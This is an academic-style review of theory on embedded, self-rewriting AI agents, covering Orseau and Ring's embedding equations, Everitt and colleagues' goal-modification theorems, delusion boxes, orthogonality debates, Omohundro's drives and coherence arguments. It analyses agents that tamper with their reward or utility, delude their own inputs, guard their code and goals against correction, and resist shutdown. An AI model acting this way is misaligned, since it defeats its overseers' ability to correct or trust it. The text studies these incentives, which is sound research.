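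Limiting an agent's resources does not make the agent part of its world either. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only environments with descriptions shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. To simulate all of them, the predictor has to run for more than *t* steps per turn. Any world that contains it must also run for more than *t* steps per turn, so the predictor rules that world out and, as Soares remarks, would assign zero probability to its own existence. Hutter's bounded version of AIXI has limits of this kind.

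### Moving the program into the world

Orseau and Ring take down the wall between agent and environment in stages. They begin by combining bounded optimality with the universal intelligence measure. Their first agent has a fixed number of computation steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory, which has to hold both its code and everything it remembers. At each turn, it outputs an action and the program that it will run next:

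$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(hao) + V(\pi_{t+1}, hao)\bigr].$$

Here ρ is the environment, or a mixture of environments weighted by how likely they seem, and γ is the weight of each time step. This formula has the value of whatever program comes next where AIXI's planning formula has a maximum, so a bad next program lowers the total.

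The agent also receives only the latest observation, *o*ₜ₋₁. It can remember earlier observations only by writing them into its successor's code, so memory and self-modification are the same operation for this agent.

So far, only the agent can change its code. In the second stage, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment may install it, damage it or replace it with something else. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because both it and the environment can read and write its memory. An outside computer with unlimited power still runs the code.

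At this stage, the formula correctly ranks the three programs in the button example, whether or not any of them has information about what the button does. A program that presses the button at once scores 1, because the formula also counts the nine steps after the program is overwritten, in which it earns nothing. A program that always pulls the lever scores 5. The best program scores 5.5 by pulling the lever nine times and pressing the button on the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose.

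A space-embedded agent can also predict changes to itself, such as engineers giving it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring argue that neither AIXI nor its bounded version can make such predictions even in principle. They say the same of the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Outsiders could send a Gödel machine new code with a proof that the code is better, but that covers only changes the machine accepts.

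If an environment can read an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. This is because for any agent π, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever to an agent whose code matches π's and 1 forever to any other agent. Leike and Hutter's similar result for ordinary policies relied on agents behaving differently. Here, two programs that would always choose the same actions can receive opposite rewards because their code differs.

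The result rules out a program that does best in every environment, but it does not imply that every program does badly on average. An environment must contain a description of π to recognise it, so the shortest description of the environment is about as long as the shortest description of π. If simpler environments get more weight in the average, an environment that singles out a long and complicated program will get very little.

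An environment that can write to an agent's memory creates further problems. Hibbard describes a companion paper in which Orseau and Ring construct an environment where every deterministic reward-seeking agent earns 0, while an agent that chooses at random among *n* actions has an expected reward of 1/*n*. They also conclude that agents cannot always be certain whether something has altered their memory. Hibbard suggests that a realistic agent could keep cryptographic keys in a small amount of secure memory and use them to check the rest. This is sensible engineering, but it restores part of the separation between agent and environment that the framework had removed.

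In the last stage, space-time embedding, the environment also runs the agent. The agent no longer needs a separate time limit, because the world determines how much computing it gets. It may even be able to improve the physical device that it runs on. Each turn used to have two moves, in which the agent wrote a proposal and the environment wrote the result. Now the environment computes both, so Orseau and Ring merge them. In Hibbard's slightly tidier notation, the final definition is

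$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} v(\pi_{1:1}),$$

$$v(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1} \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\bigl[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + v(\pi_{1:t+1})\bigr].$$

- π₁ is the initial program, which may be at most *l* bits long. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.
- The sequence from π₁ to πₜ records what the agent has consisted of at each step so far.
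- ρ gives the probability of what the agent will consist of next, given that record.
- *u* scores the record, and γ says how much each step counts.
- *v* is the expected total of all the weighted scores still to come.

The optimal agent is the string of at most *l* bits that leads to the highest expected score once its programmers place it in the world and let the world run. The limit *l* is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, so the agent can grow later.

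Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell switches on or off at every step according to the state of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, some of which form a pattern they call its "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. If *l* is large enough, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react in sophisticated ways.

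The agent in this example has no code apart from its cells, and the same rule updates those cells and all the others. The definition still gives every starting square a score, and it doesn't require the agent to represent itself, which seems difficult for any agent that has to calculate the effects of its own calculations. The equation evaluates how each candidate does in the world and selects the best one, however that candidate deals with self-reference.

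### What the equation leaves open

The utility function *u* is not part of the agent. Orseau and Ring point out that *u* and γ belong to the definition of *v* and need not appear anywhere in the winning program. A system could delete every trace of a goal from its code, and its score would still depend on the same *u*. The standard stays the same however many times the system rewrites itself, but only because someone outside the system chose *u*. The definition does not measure how well a system pursues its own goals.

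The boundary of the agent is much less stable. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that it may blur or disappear as soon as the agent and the environment interact. After the first few steps, πₜ may do no more than pick out the part of the world that *u* depends on. The heart might drift away from the original square, or *u* might count live cells over the whole grid. In the second case, the best starting pattern could be one that breaks up at once and scatters debris that keeps growing. It would score very well, even though by step 100 there might be nothing left that anyone would call an agent.

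The definition therefore scores the choice of an initial program, and Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define this program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. This score is useful for deciding which self-rewriting system to launch. To measure how intelligent a system is after a year of rewriting itself, someone could treat its current contents as a new π₁. But the equation doesn't specify which bits of the world to include, so they would have to decide that first.

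The winner also may not have to be intelligent at all. If gliders only ever came from the left, a solid barrier on that side might protect the heart better than any pattern that learned or reacted. To favour intelligence, ρ has to include enough variety that no simple defence works everywhere. Legg and Hutter got that variety by averaging over all computable environments with fixed weights. Orseau and Ring allow ρ to be a universal mixture adjusted by what people know about the world, or an accurate model of the real world, but they do not say how to construct either, and they write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

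Hibbard calls the framework elegant and agrees that it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way for an agent to evolve. But it achieves this by assuming very little, and it gives no method for calculating ρ, so he denies that it can be the basis of a solution to the problem of evolving, embedded agents. Soares similarly objects that the framework sheds little light on how an agent could learn about the world that contains it, because it needs a ρ that already describes our beliefs about that world. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that a framework that assumes so little is a useful theory of intelligence, and *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* suggests that someone who optimises every bit of a program for one particular world is really building a tool.

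Hibbard's objection seems only partly right as a criticism of the definition. Once someone supplies ρ, *u*, γ and *l*, the equation gives a definite answer, including in cases like the button where the standard framework goes wrong. Bounded optimality also leaves people to supply its environments and their probabilities. But Orseau and Ring wanted an equation whose solution might lead to real intelligent machines, and Hibbard's objection is strong if the equation is judged by that aim. They also concede that their framework may be a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI, because it hides the agent's actions and makes them harder to reason about.

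Using universal weights for ρ would not be straightforward either. Soares notes that a given program is absent from almost all computable environments, so testing it on all of them would be strange. Testing it only on environments that contain it requires defining what it means for an environment to contain a program, and he reports that researchers have found this hard to formalise.

Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of itself. A limited agent cannot work out what it would conclude with more computing power, because that would take the computing power it lacks, and the world keeps changing while it computes. But with the computing power it has, it can calculate how valuable its past actions turned out to be and train a model to predict such values. Because the model's forecasts are based on the agent's own past, they are likely to be least reliable for a rewrite unlike anything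 the agent has tried before.

### Embedded versions of universal AI since 2025

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the boundary more precise. They also represent an agent as a small automaton run by its environment, such as the Game of Life. They prove a condition under which this automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent that acts on a world it can only partly observe. The condition is that the automaton's input cells are exactly the cells outside the region holding its internal state that can affect that state over the next *k* steps.

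A system then either has the boundary or lacks it. A coding agent might, for example, edit its own source files and then restart from them. If those files count as part of its input or internal state, the boundary may hold, and rewriting them is an ordinary change of state. If the agent is described as receiving only prompts and test results, the files are a second input channel and the boundary does not hold. Standard definitions could therefore still apply to many self-rewriting systems if people draw the boundary widely enough.

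Lewandowski and colleagues add that an embedded agent always has less capacity than its environment, however large the agent grows. They criticise Orseau and Ring's work for leaving out the problem of learning with limited capacity. Their own objective rewards an agent for behaviour that grows more complex but remains predictable from its past experience, so an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain this kind of behaviour, while deep linear networks did better as their capacity increased.

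*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) also treats AI systems as embedded and limited in resources. It puts budgets for observation, action, computing and memory into a single objective, and argues that a system's usefulness is best understood by looking at people, tools and environment together. This is closer to how people deploy AI than the Game of Life is, but so far it is mainly a research programme.

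Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep AIXI's unlimited reasoning but replace its hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about "universes", each of which includes the agent and the way it learns. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. In the button example, it could consider a universe in which all its actions after the first press are to do nothing, which AIXI cannot do. The paper focuses mainly on agents that interact with one another. If two copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, an embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and cooperate. Under standard game theory, both would defect. What counts as the best behaviour can therefore depend on whether the agent includes itself in its model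 of the world.

The guarantee that the agent's predictions will converge on the truth requires the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses. This is hard to arrange when the universe contains the agent. The guarantee therefore relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

Wyeth and Hutter show that prediction can fail without such a device. They study "joint AIXI", which predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, in an environment that only repeats each of the agent's bits back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture does not have this problem. The sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose them, so nobody knows whether the failure would occur in practice. After a standard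 correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

They prefer a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, partly because a program with unlimited time can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. But they describe the agent's unlimited computation as a serious limitation, and consider it an open question how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Much of what a real program gains by rewriting itself is speed or memory, which an agent with unlimited computation doesn't need.

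## What does achieving goals mean for a system that can change its goals?

In Orseau and Ring's equation, the utility function stays outside the system, so the system can't change it by rewriting itself. But many systems would store a representation of their goal in their own code, where a rewrite could change it. Suppose a system's first goal is to win at chess, and by playing well it earns 0.6 points per step, or 6 over ten steps. It could instead replace that goal with one that awards 1 point per step whatever happens, and stop playing. Over ten steps, it would then score 10 by the new goal and 0 by the old one, so how intelligent it is judged to be depends on which goal is used.

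*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* describes how a system could change its own goals. In its example, a generally intelligent program plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for making legal moves and winning. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and it submits one that sets its utility function to return 1 in every situation. After that, it only has to keep anyone from changing the function back.

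### How an agent values a change of goal

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter wrote the paper to formalise Steve Omohundro's argument that an intelligent system will protect its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its later versions pursue it too. As in their model of policy changes, each action is a pair, *a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, *u*ₜ₊₁), but here the second part sets the agent's next utility function. The agent keeps its goal by choosing its current utility function again. The model overstates what real systems can do, because it lets the agent install any utility function at any step.

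The value of such an action depends on which utility function scores the future, and on which policy the agent expects to make its later choices. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by their answers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Bigr]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Bigr]\\
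\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. An expectation labelled "present" is calculated as if the agent will follow its present policy at every later step, and one labelled "future" uses whatever policy the agent will have at each step. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step, while the other two use the function they have now.

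Assuming the system stops playing once it has the new goal, the three agents would value the options in the chess example as follows.

| First action | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play, and keep the goal throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Play, and swap the goal | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Stop playing, and swap the goal | 10 | 5.4 | 0 |

These figures hold for ten equally weighted steps and for an endless run in which each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before.

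The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy is worth more to such an agent than one that always installs a utility function returning 1 for every outcome, because no step can score higher than 1. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the change. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep receiving that score.

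The ignorant agent is indifferent between the first two rows because it assumes that its present policy will keep playing chess, so it expects 6 either way. The theorem for this agent is that two policies have the same value if they differ only in the modification they make. The agent may therefore swap goals by accident, which is the same mistake as pressing the button that overwrites the program, and earn 0.6 by its first goal instead of the 6 it expected.

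The realistic agent keeps its goal. If its present policy is the best one by *u*₁, the first utility function, it rejects any successor that would do worse by *u*₁ after some possible percept. The model gives every percept a probability above zero, so installing that successor would lower the expected total utility. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so every successor the agent installs still acts optimally by *u*₁, at least in the situations it reaches. The agent may rewrite itself to run faster if its behaviour stays as good. Hibbard's earlier proof assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, but this proof holds however the agent breaks ties.

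Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* turns this into a design for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The agent uses its current reward function to score simulated runs of the policies it might follow. If that function rewards collecting diamonds, the agent judges every plan by how many diamonds it would yield, including plans that would change the reward function.

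"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's performance, which Everitt and colleagues measure by the *u*₁ it can expect over its whole course, assuming that *u*₁ captures what people want from it. They call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises that same quantity. A designer can use the theorem to build an agent that will not abandon its goal, but the theorem gives no independent reason to measure intelligence by the first goal. The hedonistic agent makes no mistake by its own value function.

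The theorem also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and knows what each modification will do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents with bounded rationality, whose performance may deteriorate exponentially and whose goals may gradually drift.

### The delusion box and the Simpleton Gambit

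An agent can also make its goal trivial to achieve without changing it. If the chess program altered the board display to always show a win, neither *u*₁ nor the program's code would change. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models an agent that can rewrite its own inputs by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action includes a program that the box runs on the world's output, and the agent observes the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, all with the same unlimited planning ability as AIXI.

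- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward in its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations meet some condition, and the payoff halves with each step of delay. It programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It makes the box produce something easy to predict.
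- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The box would hide the complicated world from which it could learn most, so it does not keep using the box.

Ring and Orseau calculate that if the first agent expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it will use the box by the time the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects 0.6 a step would therefore start deluding itself by the time it was about 71 per cent sure the box existed.

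Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs, and that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialised to be a general remedy. But the argument about the reinforcement-learning agent hardly needs a proof, because the agent's utility function is the reward it observes, and the box gives it the maximum reward.

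This is a problem for anyone who would settle the chess example by always using the first goal. If the first goal is "maximise the reward you observe", a system that deludes itself from the start scores 10 by that goal. The universal intelligence measure would also give it a high score, because it adds up the reward that reaches the agent. Everitt and colleagues note that a utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as its inputs, so a designer could write a goal that the box does not satisfy, but only if they foresee the box.

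Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and write the agent's code. They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a "survival agent", which scores 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise. In their simplest case, the only other program the agent could become is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. With the box available, the reinforcement-learning agent gets the maximum reward exactly as long as its code survives, so its optimal behaviour is the same as the survival agent's, whatever its designers meant the reward to encourage. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but to achieve its goal it must find things out as well.

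The simpleton also gives its name to a thought experiment that LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* traces to Ring and Orseau's work of the same year. An agent can take an action that brings more reward than any other, but the action also modifies the agent so that it can only perform a default action afterwards. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If the gambit yields 10 in total and ordinary play yields 6, accepting best serves the original goal, and involves no change of goal or delusion. If the agent is wrong about the offer, it gets nothing and still loses its ability to act. With these figures, it should accept only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the offer is genuine.

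Accepting the gambit is a successful decision, but the resulting program would fail almost any test of intelligence because it does the same thing in every situation. The phrase "success at achieving goals" usually doesn't separate a decision from the program it produces. Under a definition that covers the whole course from the start, the system scores highly. It scores close to the bottom under one that covers only the present program, even though the goal is the same.

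### Should an intelligent system question its goals?

The agents discussed so far all evaluate their options by some goal, but none considers whether that goal is worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a generally intelligent system would consider this.

Müller and Cannon criticize an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The first concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a higher level. The second concerns instrumental intelligence,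 the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal, and Legg and Hutter's definition is one of their examples. If the two senses differ, the argument is invalid, and definitions of instrumental intelligence describe only part of intelligence.

Müller and Cannon's evidence that the two differ comes from people, who reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think there were better things to do. An adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames. A foot soldier solves the problem of carrying out orders and staying alive, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon add that formal decision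 theory allows a utility function to change with experience, and they quote O. B. Vassend, who finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected this possibility.

According to Müller and Cannon, people who worry about AI already assume that a system can reason beyond the task it was given. They suppose that a program that plays Go would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But they apparently suppose it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system could realise the first two things but not the others.

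In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But to decide whether another goal is better, the system needs a criterion, and until it changes its goal, that criterion is its current goal, as it is for the realistic agent. A system that maximises paperclips would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips, which it usually would not.

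Häggström also thinks that the Go program may reject ethical thoughts because it is intelligent. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, since the claim is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is just as false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means more suffering, the program could conclude that the claim is true without being motivated by it.

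He does describe one case in which the paperclip system would rewrite its goal. A more powerful AI reads the system's source code and tells it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the system refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the system agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Under the usual theories of rational choice, the system agrees because doing so produces more paperclips. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not exclude this, since it assumes that what an agent perceives does not depend on its self-modifications, and here it does. So even an agent that judges everything by its current goal may give that goal up when doing so better achieves it.

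The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not see that paperclips are a poor thing to value. Häggström answered that if it did switch goals for that reason, its goal all along had been to maximise paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to maximise them. This answer is consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to define intelligence by success at goals. One can redescribe any change of goal as the pursuit of a more complicated goal that was there from the start. Nobody could then say what the original goal was, or how well the system had achieved it, until the system had stopped changing.

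Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and knowing them makes the system act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. He also admits "a bit of circularity" in his answer to Lindenfors, which assumes that stable final goals are possible.

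## Would self-rewriting make a system more rational, and by which standard?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that self-rewriting would produce the stable final goals that Häggström assumes. He claimed that a system able to improve itself would clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function and try to act like the rational agent of economics. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. If he is right, the rational-agent definitions should fit future self-rewriting systems better than present ones, because each rewrite would bring a system closer to the agent they describe.

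### From wasted resources to a utility function

An agent is rational in the economists' sense if it has a utility function *u* and a set of probabilities *P*, and always takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o),$$

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*. Omohundro's argument that self-improvement leads to such an agent has five steps.

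1. Almost any goal requires resources, such as time, space, matter and energy.
2. A change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. A system with a goal therefore has a strong reason to look for improvements.
3. Some patterns of choice use up resources and bring no benefit, even by the system's own values.
4. Decision theorists have proved that an agent with none of these patterns behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
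5. A system that finds and removes the patterns will therefore come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser. It will also protect its utility function, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does.

The simplest wasteful pattern in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a circular preference. Suppose a system prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis. It starts in Chicago and makes three trips, each to a city it prefers to the one it is in. If each trip costs $100, it ends up back in Chicago with $300 less, and the same preferences would lead it to repeat the loop.

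Inconsistent probabilities waste resources too. A system that gives rain and dry weather each a 60 per cent chance would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Evolution and markets also select against these mistakes, but only in situations that come up. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month, because birds had not evolved around shiny bumpers. A system that can inspect its own code could look for weaknesses that nothing has exploited yet, so Omohundro expects it to become more rational than any animal.

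The second step is disputed. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects its conclusion, though he allows that an AI's "wants" may be only a metaphor for how it acts when it maximises an objective. Omohundro himself warns that a rewrite that subtly changed a system's goals could be disastrous by the standard of its present goals, and he expects the system to study itself carefully before changing anything. But if it cannot tell whether a faster version would keep the same goals, it may do better to stay as it is. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that some people have no desire to improve themselves, which counts as evidence against a universal drive.

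There is also a gap between the fourth step and the fifth. As *AI prediction case study 5* points out, the theorem shows that other agents or the environment can exploit a system that does not maximise expected utility, but not that the system will be driven to become a maximiser. Omohundro expects a system to remove its irrationalities only if this is not too expensive, and that exception could be large. If a flaw costs a system $3 a year and finding it would take $10,000 worth of computing, a sensible system would leave it alone.

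### What the theorems establish

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales describes the argument from exploitation as surprisingly simple. It holds that highly capable systems will avoid exploitation and that only expected-utility maximisers can do so, so we should expect such systems to behave as if they maximise expected utility. The theorems used to support this kind of argument are known as coherence theorems, and people disagree about both what they prove and what would follow if they proved what the argument needs.

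Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because a utility function can assign any number to any complete history of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. Likewise, the trips between Chicago, New York and Memphis maximise the utility of someone who enjoys driving in circles. The claim that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out any behaviour.

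This weakens Omohundro's argument as support for the rational-agent definitions. Those definitions measure success at goals such as winning games or earning reward, and a system can be perfectly coherent without having such a goal. A coherent system can also have very bad judgement. If it is certain it will win every lottery, it may have consistent preferences and probabilities and still soon lose its money on tickets.

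Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. Her reply depends on what is happening inside the system. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

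Grace's software example is an assistant that deals with a gym on someone's behalf. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, but weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that its choices maximise. Grace thinks it would probably become a shrewder version of itself, with a steady exchange rate between money and gym access, rather than something that values odd sequences of purchases for their own sake.

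This seems right for systems that have something like preferences inside them. But anyone who follows Legg and Hutter in judging a system purely by its results can't use this argument, because an incoherent assistant may look the same from outside as one with strange tastes. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that people have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

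A more basic objection is that the theorems do not prove that incoherent agents waste resources. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post by Dan H and Elliott Thornley listed in the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* index, challenges the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy completeness and a few other axioms, but it does not show that an agent with incomplete preferences will waste resources.

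Suppose a system prefers a $60 voucher to a $50 voucher but has no preference between a painting and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because one that gave the painting the same number as each voucher would also give the vouchers the same number as each other. The system looks exploitable, since someone could swap its $60 voucher for the painting and then the painting for the $50 voucher. Thornley answers that the system can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the $60 voucher, it refuses the $50 one and keeps the painting. It ends up with nothing it considers worse than what it started with, even though it does not maximise a utility function.

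A self-rewriting system could therefore fix this weakness in at least two ways, by completing its preferences or by installing the rule. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect the waste to disappear, but not a way to predict which repair the system will choose.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a system able to commit itself in advance would still tend to complete its preferences. For example, a system might value wins at chess and wins at checkers, with no exchange rate between them. It will get one of two equally likely offers: ten more chess wins for one fewer checkers win, or ten more checkers wins for one fewer chess win. It has no preference between accepting and refusing either offer, so it might refuse whichever one arrives. But a policy of accepting either offer would give it an expected gain of 4.5 wins at each game, and by adopting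 that policy it fixes at least a rough exchange rate. This restores some of the pressure that Omohundro described, as long as the system can foresee the offers and compare policies for handling them.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) argues that relying on expected utility restricts AI systems to narrow applications, which it calls "small worlds". In decision theory, a small world is one where the agent can list the relevant possibilities in advance. A program about to write a much more capable successor would have trouble doing this, because the successor may think of options that the program cannot.

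### How small errors can grow

Omohundro's argument also assumes that a system judges its rewrites well enough to become more rational. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* examines what happens when those judgments are slightly wrong. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak start with the model in which Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent can safely modify itself. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

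Write *Q*(*h*, π) for the discounted utility to expect if policy π takes over after history *h*, including the effects of any later policies that it installs. An agent is an ε-optimiser at *h* if its *Q* is within ε of the best possible. If an agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, its policy πₜ at step *t* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,[Q(h_t, \pi_t)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[Q(h_t, \pi_1)] - \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

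The inequality compares the policy in force at step *t* with the original policy, restored at the same step. Discounting reduces a loss of δ at step *t* to γᵗ⁻¹δ when measured from the first step. The agent's total error measured from the first step is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum possible loss.

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10. An initial error of 0.1, or 1 per cent of that maximum, allows the following losses.

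| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.3 |
| 23 | 1.0 |
| 34 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to these limits. At every step, the agent takes either a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0, then replaces itself with a slightly different version. With the numbers above, the first 44 versions take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Measured from the first step, this plan loses only about 0.097 out of 10, so the agent counts as nearly perfect. But from step 45 onward, it earns none of the reward still available.

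The error stays small if it lies in the agent's knowledge and the agent chooses perfectly given that knowledge. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65, which also does not grow over time. The loss does not grow for an agent that discounts the future too steeply either. These agents reject any successor that would do worse by their own slightly mistaken standards, so the mistake does not build up.

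These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that real systems would deteriorate so badly. In their model, the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, no human corrects it, and the modifications themselves affect neither the environment nor the utility function. They also put a hard limit on the size of the initial error instead of giving errors a probability distribution. They suspect that other realistic models would give similar results but have not shown this.

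The result depends heavily on the discount rate. With γ = 0.5, the same error of 0.1 allows a total loss by the sixth step. For someone who really cares half as much about each step as about the one before, this is a loss of only 0.1. But if designers care about the distant future and discount it only to make planning manageable, an agent that is almost perfectly rational by the standard in its code may be useless to them.

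A fixed program with a counter could also fail this way, by taking the good action 44 times and then stopping. But designers can give a fixed program a decision procedure that errs by at most ε in every situation, and that procedure will still be running at step 45, whereas a self-rewriting program may have replaced it by then. Omohundro's convergence therefore needs a check that keeps working through the rewrites.

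### Newcomb's problem for a program that can rewrite itself

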